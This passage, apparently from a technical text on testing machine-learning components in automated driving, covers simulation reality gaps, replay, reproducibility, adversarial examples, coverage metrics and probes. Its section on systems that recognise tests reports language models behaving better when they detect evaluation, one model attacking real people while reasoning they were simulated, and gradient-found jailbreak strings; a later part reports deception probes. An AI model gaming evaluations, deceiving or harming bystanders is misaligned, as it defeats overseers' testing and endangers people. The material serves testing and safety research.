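Testers also mix the methods, for example by having a real car drive around an empty hall while its software receives simulated images, or real camera images with virtual obstacles inserted. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the driving network's internal representation of the next moment and feeds it directly to the later layers. This removes the need to render images but leaves the layers that process them untested.

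### How well simulation predicts reality

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways it misleads testers. They gain false confidence if the simulator is easier to drive in than real roads, and they get false alarms if it causes failures that would not happen on real roads.

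An experiment with a small indoor car produced both. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a virtual copy of the car and its track and compared two driving systems. One was a single network that turned camera images into steering commands. The other was modular, with a depth sensor to find obstacles and separate programs to plan a path and follow it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. Neither system failed on an easy course, whichever method the researchers used. The harder course and a second, unfamiliar room gave these failures:

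| | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, virtual obstacles in real images | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, single network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, modular system | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, single network | 0 of 3 | not tried | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular system | 0 of 3 | not tried | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

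A tester who relied on the simulator would have rejected the network for the course it could drive and approved it for the room where it always failed. The simulated car also turned left more tightly, with a radius about 0.8 metres smaller than the real car's 1.8 metres. But perception mattered more. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation.

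The numbers are small, and even if the modular system had the same failure rate in both settings, all four failures would occur in the real runs about 4% of the time. The network had also learned only from real images, so its unfamiliarity with the simulator's images may explain the false alarms. A toy car in a laboratory is weak evidence about any particular road vehicle, but it shows that a simulator can both miss real failures and produce false ones.

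Results from full-sized cars look much better. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 138 real episodes at intersections and 75 on curves with simulated versions of the same episodes, using a simulator that NVIDIA built from recordings of real drives. The correlation between simulation and reality (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none) exceeded 0.9 for both the nearest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. In the same kind of comparison for a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07.

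A high correlation doesn't mean that the values agree. A simulator that makes every gap two metres too wide has a correlation of 1 with reality and is dangerously optimistic. Luo and colleagues therefore use paired runs to correct the simulated average:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (β/k) · Σ G′ⱼ

F is the real measurement in each of n episodes, G is the simulated measurement for the same episode, and G′ is the measurement from each of k further episodes that exist only in simulation. The weight β depends on the correlation between F and G. If the simulator is always off by two metres, the error appears in both G and G′ and cancels out. For the nearest distance at intersections, 138 real episodes and 781 simulated ones gave an average as precise as one from 807 real episodes. For the robot, the method hardly reduced the number of real episodes needed.

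There are two reasons for caution about the driving result. First, the same driving software produced the recordings and drove in the simulator, so the simulated car probably stayed close to the recorded path, where a reconstruction is most accurate. Second, the measures are averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that averages may miss the rare cases that matter most for safety.

Developers often need to know only which version of a system is better. Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving model in generated video and found that they ranked the same as in tests with real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late, presumably negative because the two scales run in opposite directions. With only six versions, however, a correlation of that size is compatible with a true strength of anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99, by the usual approximation.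 Xiaomi also presents the two measures as examples and gives no results for others.

Such comparisons rarely trace an error from the sensor data to the safety outcome. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 measured more than one of the things that can differ, such as the sensor data, the system's behaviour, the car's motion and the safety outcome. A study that shows only that simulated images look more realistic doesn't show whether the car brakes in the same places. One practical check is to change only the simulator. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares the same driving systems on generated and reconstructed images, with the same traffic and starting positions. Any difference in the driving then comes from the images, although agreement between two simulators can't rule out an error they share.

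### Where a replay stops being valid

Replay uses real images from the recorded car's camera, so it seems to avoid the reality gap. However, the images remain correct only as long as the system under test would have driven the same way as that car.

Suppose a driver at 70 km/h sees a person 70 metres ahead and brakes after one second, slowing by 6 metres per second every second. The system under test, shown the recording, brakes equally hard but immediately. Two seconds into the recording, the driver's car has travelled 35.9 metres and is 34 metres from the person. The system's car would have travelled 26.9 metres and would still be 43 metres away. Every later image shows the person closer than they would be if the system were driving, so the system is tested on a more dangerous situation than its own braking would have produced.

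The replay is still valid for the detector alone, because drawing a box doesn't move the camera. It is also valid for the system's first decision. After that, the test has to be closed-loop, meaning that the system's actions affect what it receives next, rather than open-loop, in which they don't. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, applies this distinction to NAVSIM, a popular benchmark. In NAVSIM's first version, the driving system plans once from recorded images, and a program calculates where the plan would take the car over the next few seconds. The survey counts this as open-loop even though it involves simulation, because the system never receives input that reflects the consequences of its plan.

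AlpaSim, the simulator used in *Lao Siji* (2026) to test a modified version of the driving software openpilot, reconstructs a recorded street and redraws it from wherever the system has steered the car, but the other road users still repeat their recorded movements. If the system brakes earlier than the original driver did, a car following closely may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. The tester would have to discard that collision or give the other cars a model of how drivers react. Such a model brings back the reality gap in another form, because the modelled drivers may behave differently from real ones.

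Whether the other vehicles in a driving test can react affects the scores. Luo and colleagues compared simpler replay tests, in which other vehicles followed fixed paths, with tests in which they reacted. The two kinds of test had a correlation of only about 0.43 on the share of intersection scenes that came within a second of a collision, and 0.79 on the average distance from the expected path near long vehicles. Replay seems least reliable for close encounters in which road users respond to each other.

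### Repeating a test

To repeat a test exactly, the tester has to restore everything that affects the output, including things people don't usually think of as inputs. The industry white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical solutions essentially deterministic. That fairly describes training. A trained network only does arithmetic, but the arithmetic can vary too, and the white paper mentions rounding as a concern.

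Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the way it splits them can depend on how much other work it has.

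In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on a language model. They sent Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times, asking it to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They had switched off the random draw, so every reply should have been the same. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 pieces of text. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

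The server had been processing requests in groups whose size depended on demand, and the group size affected how numbers were rounded. The differences were tiny, but they were enough to reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable words, and every later word depends on the ones before it. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition never changed, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

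A detector rarely shows such a large effect, because it doesn't feed its output back into itself. But if it reports people only above a confidence of 0.5, a rounding difference can make a detection at 0.4999999 appear or disappear. Testers who need to repeat a test exactly have to record the hardware and software libraries along with the image and parameters.

Testers also have to know which model they tested. A company that offers a model over the internet can replace it without changing the model's name, and testers may then be unable to reproduce last month's failure. For a model in a car, they can avoid this problem by storing a copy of the parameter file. Retraining on the same data does not reproduce the model unless the developers also keep the random starting values, the order of the examples and the arithmetic the same. Yan and colleagues' two networks differed only in their starting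 values, but they gave different answers for a tenth of the test images.

Closed-loop tests add variation from the surroundings. Some simulators give different outcomes when a tester repeats the same run, and real vehicles certainly do. The modular system in the small-car experiment failed four of eight real runs on one course with the obstacles in the same places. A tester who had stopped after one run would have had an even chance of seeing no problem. Even eight runs give only a rough estimate of the true failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 84%.

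### Searching with gradients

Networks are easier to control than code in one respect. Training calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, with the images held fixed. A tester can hold the parameters fixed and calculate how each pixel should change instead:

x ← x − η · ∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y*)

Here y* is the output the tester wants to force, such as "no pedestrian", and η is again the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ gives the best direction for changing all 921,600 values at once, and computing it takes little more work than running the network a few times. Testers seldom get such guidance from ordinary code. SMIRK's alarm is off when a person is 90 metres away and still off at 89, so a tester can't tell from its output that moving the person closer will eventually switch it on. A programmer can find the answer by reading the four-second rule, but reading gets harder as a program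 gains more conditions.

The search usually produces an adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network give a wrong answer. In the best-known one, published by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too slight for people to notice, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

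Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a score depends on 921,600 pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing every value by two steps out of 255, always in the direction that raises the score, adds 921,600 × 2 × 0.0001 = 184. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is √921,600 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.19, which is 960 times smaller.

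This calculation also suggests why such inputs matter little when nobody is trying to cause harm. Camera noise is unlikely to line up with a network's weights. An adversarial example proves that a bad input exists close to a good one, but doesn't show how often the system would fail on the road. In terms of x = R(s), the search has found an x that may never be produced by any scene s.

An attacker can try to make a classifier misread a sign. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and reported in 2018 that a classifier misread it in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on the sign recognition systems of cars on the market. They reported in 2025 that some attacks worked every time on particular functions, but that the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested. They think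 one reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attack that hides the sign has to work from the moment the sign comes into view.

For language models, almost any possible input is also a realistic one, because a user can type any text. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from open models to find strings of characters that got those models to comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose parameters the researchers couldn't see. Testers should therefore expect adversarial inputs when a language model is in use.

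A tester who cares about accidents can search the scene settings instead of the pixels. If the simulator is differentiable, the tester can use the chain rule to extend the gradient from the image back to settings such as the position of the child or the sun. If not, a program can try many scenes, keep those in which the detector came closest to failing, vary them slightly and try again. This is a form of search-based testing, which ETSI lists separately from testing by adversarial attacks. The failures it finds are at least scenes that the simulator can show, and a test team can stage the worst of them on a track.

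### When a system recognises the test

A tester who restores every visible condition may still fail to set the intended one if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Written software can do this. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel software used signs such as speed and steering wheel position to detect an emissions test, and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Investigators could find the instructions for this behaviour in the code, whereas a language model can acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone writing instructions for it.

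Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, while the rate in use is 1.8%. More tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error. Monitoring the model in use is not an easy alternative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

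Researchers have measured how well models recognise tests much better than whether models act on that recognition. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were tests. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider, during a task, whether it is being tested.

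The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of the records that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that claims about safety can mislead unless they specify which of the abilities involved in evaluation awareness the researchers measured.

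Testers can try to make their tests look more like ordinary use, or they can treat the model's estimate of whether it is being tested as another condition to vary. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. The method worked on a model whose hidden behaviour they had created, and it requires access to the model's activations.

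A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

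## Observing outputs and internal nodes

After setting up the right scene, a tester has to find out what the component did with it. The final output is the easiest thing to read. The tester can also read the scores from which the component chose that output, and the neuron activations that produced those scores. Some language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading any of these takes little effort, but interpreting them is often hard.

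### Labels and confidence scores

A classifier that labels each image "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "neither" gives the tester only the label. Comparing it with the correct label shows whether the classifier was right, but not how close it came to a different answer or what in the image led to this one. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. Some of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier was relying on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier answered "horse". Ordinary tests didn't reveal this because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags.

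Most classifiers also output a confidence score for each class. The last layer computes a raw score z for every class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three classes become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

A tester can use these numbers to anticipate a failure. Suppose a simulated evening gets darker and the label stays "pedestrian" while its score falls from 97% to 80% and then to 55%. Although the label hasn't changed, the falling score gives the tester, or a search program, a reason to try a slightly darker scene.

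However, a score of 97% doesn't mean the answer has a 97% chance of being right. If every raw score a network produces were tripled, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become 6, 3 and 0, and the confidence in "pedestrian" would rise from 66.5% to 95.0%. Every label would stay the same, so accuracy would not change. Training encourages such increases, because raising the winning score still lowers the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly.

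A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network that classified CIFAR-100 images. They reduced the gap to 1.3 points by dividing all the network's raw scores by a single constant, which they chose using validation images. This correction is only reliable for images similar to the validation images, so a detector calibrated on daytime images may be overconfident at night.

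Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the top class the same 66.5% as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A network trained on handwritten digits has to divide 100% among the ten digits even when the image shows none of them. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported in 2016 that such a network classified random noise with 91% confidence.

Strange inputs can even raise the confidence. Many networks, including those in ACAS Xu, use neurons with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Multiplying all the inputs of such a network by an ever larger factor eventually makes the differences between its raw scores grow in proportion. With two classes, a difference of 1 means 73% confidence and a difference of 10 means 99.995%. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, the confidence approaches 100% for almost every input scaled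 up this way. Pixel values have an upper limit, so a camera image can't reach this extreme, but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that confidence falls as images become less familiar.

Object detectors such as SMIRK's usually convert each class's raw score separately, so the resulting scores don't have to add up to 100%. The scores can still be badly calibrated, so a tester should compare them with the actual hit rate in each condition before relying on them.

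### Variables and neurons

A tester can easily check the time to collision in Radar Logic because a programmer gave it a name, a unit and a formula. The tester can also print the activation of a neuron in the detector and get, say, 0.4, but the parameter file contains no description of what that number refers to.

People infer a neuron's meaning from the images that activate it strongly, and they can be wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates its testing method with a small imaginary network whose neurons have labels such as "Nose" and "Red", but notes in a footnote that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

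Even the scale of an activation is arbitrary. Since ReLU(2z) = 2 · ReLU(z), a developer can double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant, and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the network's output for any image. An activation of 0.4 becomes 0.8. A programmer who switches a variable from metres to feet also changes its value, but can record the new unit.

Activations reflect something about the content of an image. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues counted about 84 active neurons per image. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. *NCCR* (2025) describes a similar pattern in three digit classifiers, where a given neuron produced very similar outputs for images of the same class.

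### Coverage of code

Testers of written software use internal observations mainly to find out which parts of a program they have not yet tested. Statement coverage is the simplest measure:

statement coverage = statements that at least one test runs / all statements

Low coverage is a warning, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the program is right.

Suppose SMIRK should brake if a collision is imminent, the detector reports a pedestrian, and the image is of a familiar kind. The programmer mistakenly types "or" instead of "and" between the last two conditions, so the code brakes if a collision is imminent and either of the other conditions is true. One test in which all three conditions are true gives the right answer and achieves 100% statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the code doesn't brake. A second test, with no imminent collision, meets this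 requirement and also gives the right answer.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. Every condition and every decision must take both values, and for each condition there must be a pair of tests showing that this condition by itself can change the decision. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough for the decision as intended:

| Test | Imminent | Pedestrian | Familiar | Should brake | Faulty code brakes |
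|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Tests 3 and 4 reveal the fault. Any set of tests that satisfied MC/DC for the faulty code would also reveal it, because showing the effect of "pedestrian" would require a test like test 4.

Code coverage doesn't help with a neural network, since the same few lines of code multiply and add for every image. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and in every case the inputs executed 100% of the lines.

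### Coverage of neurons

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input raises its activation above a threshold t:

NC(T, t) = |{n : aₙ(x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and aₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n for input x. The formula in *DeepXplore* requires "all" inputs to activate the neuron, which contradicts the explanation around it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) prints the formula correctly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage.

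With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had covered all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. This leaves room for more tests to raise the coverage, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard CIFAR-10 test images covered 100% of the neurons in a network called ResNet20 with a threshold of 0, and 14% with a threshold of 0.75. The network classified only 68.7% of the images correctly, so complete coverage at the lower threshold did not indicate quality. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in a 54-layer network, from almost 100% at a threshold of 0.3 to 20% at 0.9.

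*DeepGauge* (2018) objects that neurons differ widely in the range of their outputs, so a single threshold can't suit them all. Its k-multisection coverage looks at each neuron's own range. The tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data, divides this range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ (sections of neuron n that T reaches) / (k · |N|)

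If a neuron's range of 0 to 10 is divided into five equal sections (k = 5), tests with activations of 1, 1.5 and 9 reach two of them, or 40%. Coverage also depends on k. For ResNet20, Usman and colleagues measured 98.8% with k = 10 and 71.2% with k = 1,000. A companion measure, boundary coverage, counts activations outside the training range.

Researchers have also adapted MC/DC, treating neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. The tester needs two inputs that change the decision neuron and only one of the condition neurons. Two photographs rarely differ in just one neuron, so Usman and colleagues applied the rule to groups of neurons. There are four versions, depending on whether a change in each layer means a change of sign or of value. For ResNet20, the same test images achieved 25% coverage under the strictest version and almost 100% under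 the most lenient.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that counting activated neurons gives little information about any individual input, because some images naturally activate more neurons than others without being better tests. They instead measure how much an input's activations differ from those that the training data produced.

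Let α(x) be the list of activations for input x. The first version of the measure estimates how densely the training examples' activations cluster around α(x):

f(x) = (1/M) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)),  LSA(x) = −log f(x)

M is the number of training examples, and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when its argument is near zero. An input with many similar training examples gets a high density f and therefore a low surprise.

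The second version uses distances and only works for classifiers. Suppose the network calls an image a pedestrian. The tester finds the training example with the closest activations that the network also calls a pedestrian, at distance d₁. From that example, the tester then measures the distance d₂ to the nearest example in any other class:

DSA(x) = d₁ / d₂

If d₁ is 3 and d₂ is 6, the surprise is 0.5. If d₁ is 9, the surprise is 1.5, because the image is further from its own class than that class is from its neighbour. Kim, Feldt and Yoo don't use this version for steering angles, which have no classes.

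To get a coverage figure, testers choose an upper limit for surprise, divide the range from zero to that limit into equal parts, and count the parts that contain at least one test input. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being useful. A picture of a traffic sign would surprise a network that classifies animals but would be a poor test of it.

### A fault that full coverage misses

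Even complete neuron coverage can miss an obvious fault, as a network with two hidden neurons shows. The network should compute the difference between two numbers regardless of sign, |x₁ − x₂|. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5·x₁),  output = h₁ + h₂

The 0.5 should be 1.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
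| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first two inputs together activate both neurons and give the right answers, so a tester who aims for full neuron coverage can stop there. But the input (2, 2) gives 1 instead of 0. If x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, the output is wrong whenever x₂ is more than half of x₁, which happens 75% of the time.

The finer measures can miss the fault too. The inputs (a, 0) and (0, a) set h₁ and h₂ to any positive value a, so they can reach every section of both ranges for any k, and their outputs are always right. Together with (0, 0), the first two inputs also satisfy the adapted version of MC/DC, if the output counts as the next layer. The inputs (0, 1) and (2, 2) produce the same activations in this layer, so no measure based on those activations can distinguish the two inputs. Surprise therefore doesn't help if (0, 1)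 was in the training data.

Counting combinations of active neurons would work better here, because the output is wrong for every input that activates both neurons, such as (3, 2). But when only h₂ is active, the output can be right, as for (0, 1), or wrong, as for (2, 2).

Code coverage would have missed the same mistake in written software. A program that returns x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger and x₂ − 0.5·x₁ otherwise passes the first two tests, even though they run both branches. But someone reading the program can see that the 0.5 doesn't belong there. The tester can also use a line that no test has run to work out which situation to try next. If a neuron has stayed below 0.75, though, there may be nobody who knows whether any realistic image should raise it above that.

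### How DeepXplore uses coverage

While DeepXplore searches for images on which networks disagree, it also tries to raise neuron coverage. It works in four steps:

1. It takes an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. It picks one network, j, at random, along with a neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. It changes the pixels in small steps to increase Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·aₙ(x). Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in class c, and the sum covers all the networks except j. The formula rewards an image if the other networks stay confident while network j loses confidence and neuron n becomes more active.
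4. When the networks disagree, it saves the image, records which neurons are now active, and moves on to the next image until it reaches the desired coverage.

Constraints keep the images plausible, for example by letting the program only lighten or darken the whole image. Starting from 2,000 inputs each time, Pei and colleagues found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of their 15 networks. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left, but when they darkened the image slightly, it steered right, into a guard rail.

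The method searches for disagreement as well as coverage, so its success doesn't show that coverage matters. Pei and colleagues tested this separately by running the program on digit images with λ₂ set to 0, which removes coverage from the formula, and then to 1:

| Run | Neuron coverage without and with the coverage term | Disagreements found | Average change to the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 871, 776 | 238, 283 |
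| 2 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 789, 680 | 195, 253 |
| 3 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 734, 658 | 171, 183 |

With the coverage term, the program found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, but the images differed more from the originals. Pei and colleagues see the larger difference as a benefit, because many small variations of an image may expose the same fault. But images with larger pixel changes don't necessarily expose more kinds of fault, and the researchers didn't count the kinds.

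### Does coverage measure the quality of tests?

Several studies reported benefits from coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo retrained networks on extra adversarial examples and found that choosing examples with a wide range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by up to 77.5%. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) reports that a criterion based on the importance of a system's internal components is useful and effective. Both studies used adversarial examples in their evaluations. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes at finding faults came from deliberately searching for such examples and had little to do with high coverage.

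In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 100 networks on digits and small photographs. They compared each network's coverage with estimates of its robustness, meaning how much someone must change an image to change the network's answer. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs where the one with higher coverage is more robust, minus the share where it is less robust.

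The correlation (τ) between neuron coverage and one robustness score was between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs, excluding ties. Most of the finer measures had no significant correlation or a weak negative one. The exception was a measure that counts unusually high activations, which had a weak positive correlation on the photographs.

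A tester, though, has one network and wants to know which set of test images is better. Dong and colleagues ran the same images through different networks, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. They came closer to the tester's question when they retrained the networks on adversarial examples and found that larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, did vary the tests. They modified two attack methods so that the images they produced also activated more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which steered a car. They then checked how often the attacks succeeded, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the networks' answers were spread over the possible outputs. For each property, they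 obtained 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

| Property | Strongly positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Success in causing errors | 2 | 33 |
| Natural appearance | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

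Harel-Canada and colleagues measured only plain neuron coverage, and finer criteria might do better. Dong and colleagues included k-multisection coverage and surprise adequacy in their study, as did Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. Yan, Tao and colleagues used eight networks and three data sets. They added generated images to the training data so that coverage kept rising, retrained the networks and measured how well they resisted attacks. Resistance didn't rise steadily with coverage. They also found that coverage-guided methods usually made larger and more visible changes to images, and compared such images to program inputs that break the program's own rules. Neither study tested the importance-based criterion, so that one might still do better than plain neuron coverage.

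Yang and colleagues repeated the work of Yan, Tao and colleagues with an additional data set and a larger network, and got the same result. They also retrained some networks on misclassified images that increased coverage and others on misclassified images that did not. The two groups showed no significant difference on 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This doesn't rule out a difference, but one should have been easy to see if coverage were a good guide to useful tests.

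All these studies measured quality by success against adversarial examples or resistance to them. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural images instead, with four data sets and five networks. They grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, so that near-identical failures wouldn't inflate the count. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

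A measure of how much the images differ from one another did correlate with faults. A separate, ready-made network extracts a list of features from each image, and the measure is G = det(V·Vᵀ), where each row of V holds the features of one image. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6) instead, it is more like the first and G is 0.36. Identical images give zero. A tester can calculate G without access to the network under test and before running it.

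More recent work has turned to what a coverage measure should be. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which adds up how much the activations in each layer vary and how much they vary together, without using thresholds or sections. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design breaks a basic rule of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the figure. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test has been removed.

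Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but the final value then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the highest and lowest results differed by up to 10.4%. Neural Coverage also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

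Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, co-invented surprise adequacy, a rival measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Another of the critics' arguments has less support. They dispute Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the original test images must be a stronger test set than slightly altered ones. The critics created 101 deliberately damaged networks and found that the altered images exposed 46 of them and the originals 44, which is a small difference.

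The evidence against plain neuron coverage as a measure of test quality is strong, but the evidence against the finer criteria is weaker. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, so the findings may not hold for pedestrian detectors or language models. Surprise scores may still help a tester choose which unlabelled images to label first, a more modest use than deciding whether the tests are sufficient.

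### Probes

A tester can also ask whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to read a property from them. For example, to find out whether a detector's middle layer distinguishes day from night, a tester records the activations a for 1,000 labelled images and fits the weights w and the constant b in

P(night) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

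The detector's own parameters stay fixed. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information about the time of day in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

This doesn't show that the detector uses the information. A probe might read it perfectly from a neuron that has no effect on the output. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the property, such as street lamps instead of darkness. Testers can check for this with images that contain only one of the two, such as unlit roads at night and street lamps lit during the day.

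In February 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research used probes to look for deception in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest statements, then tried them on more realistic cases, such as a simulated trader hiding illegal trades. Given one honest and one deceptive reply, the probes scored the deceptive one higher in 96% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the data set. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still did not consider this enough for a robust defence.

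### Interventions

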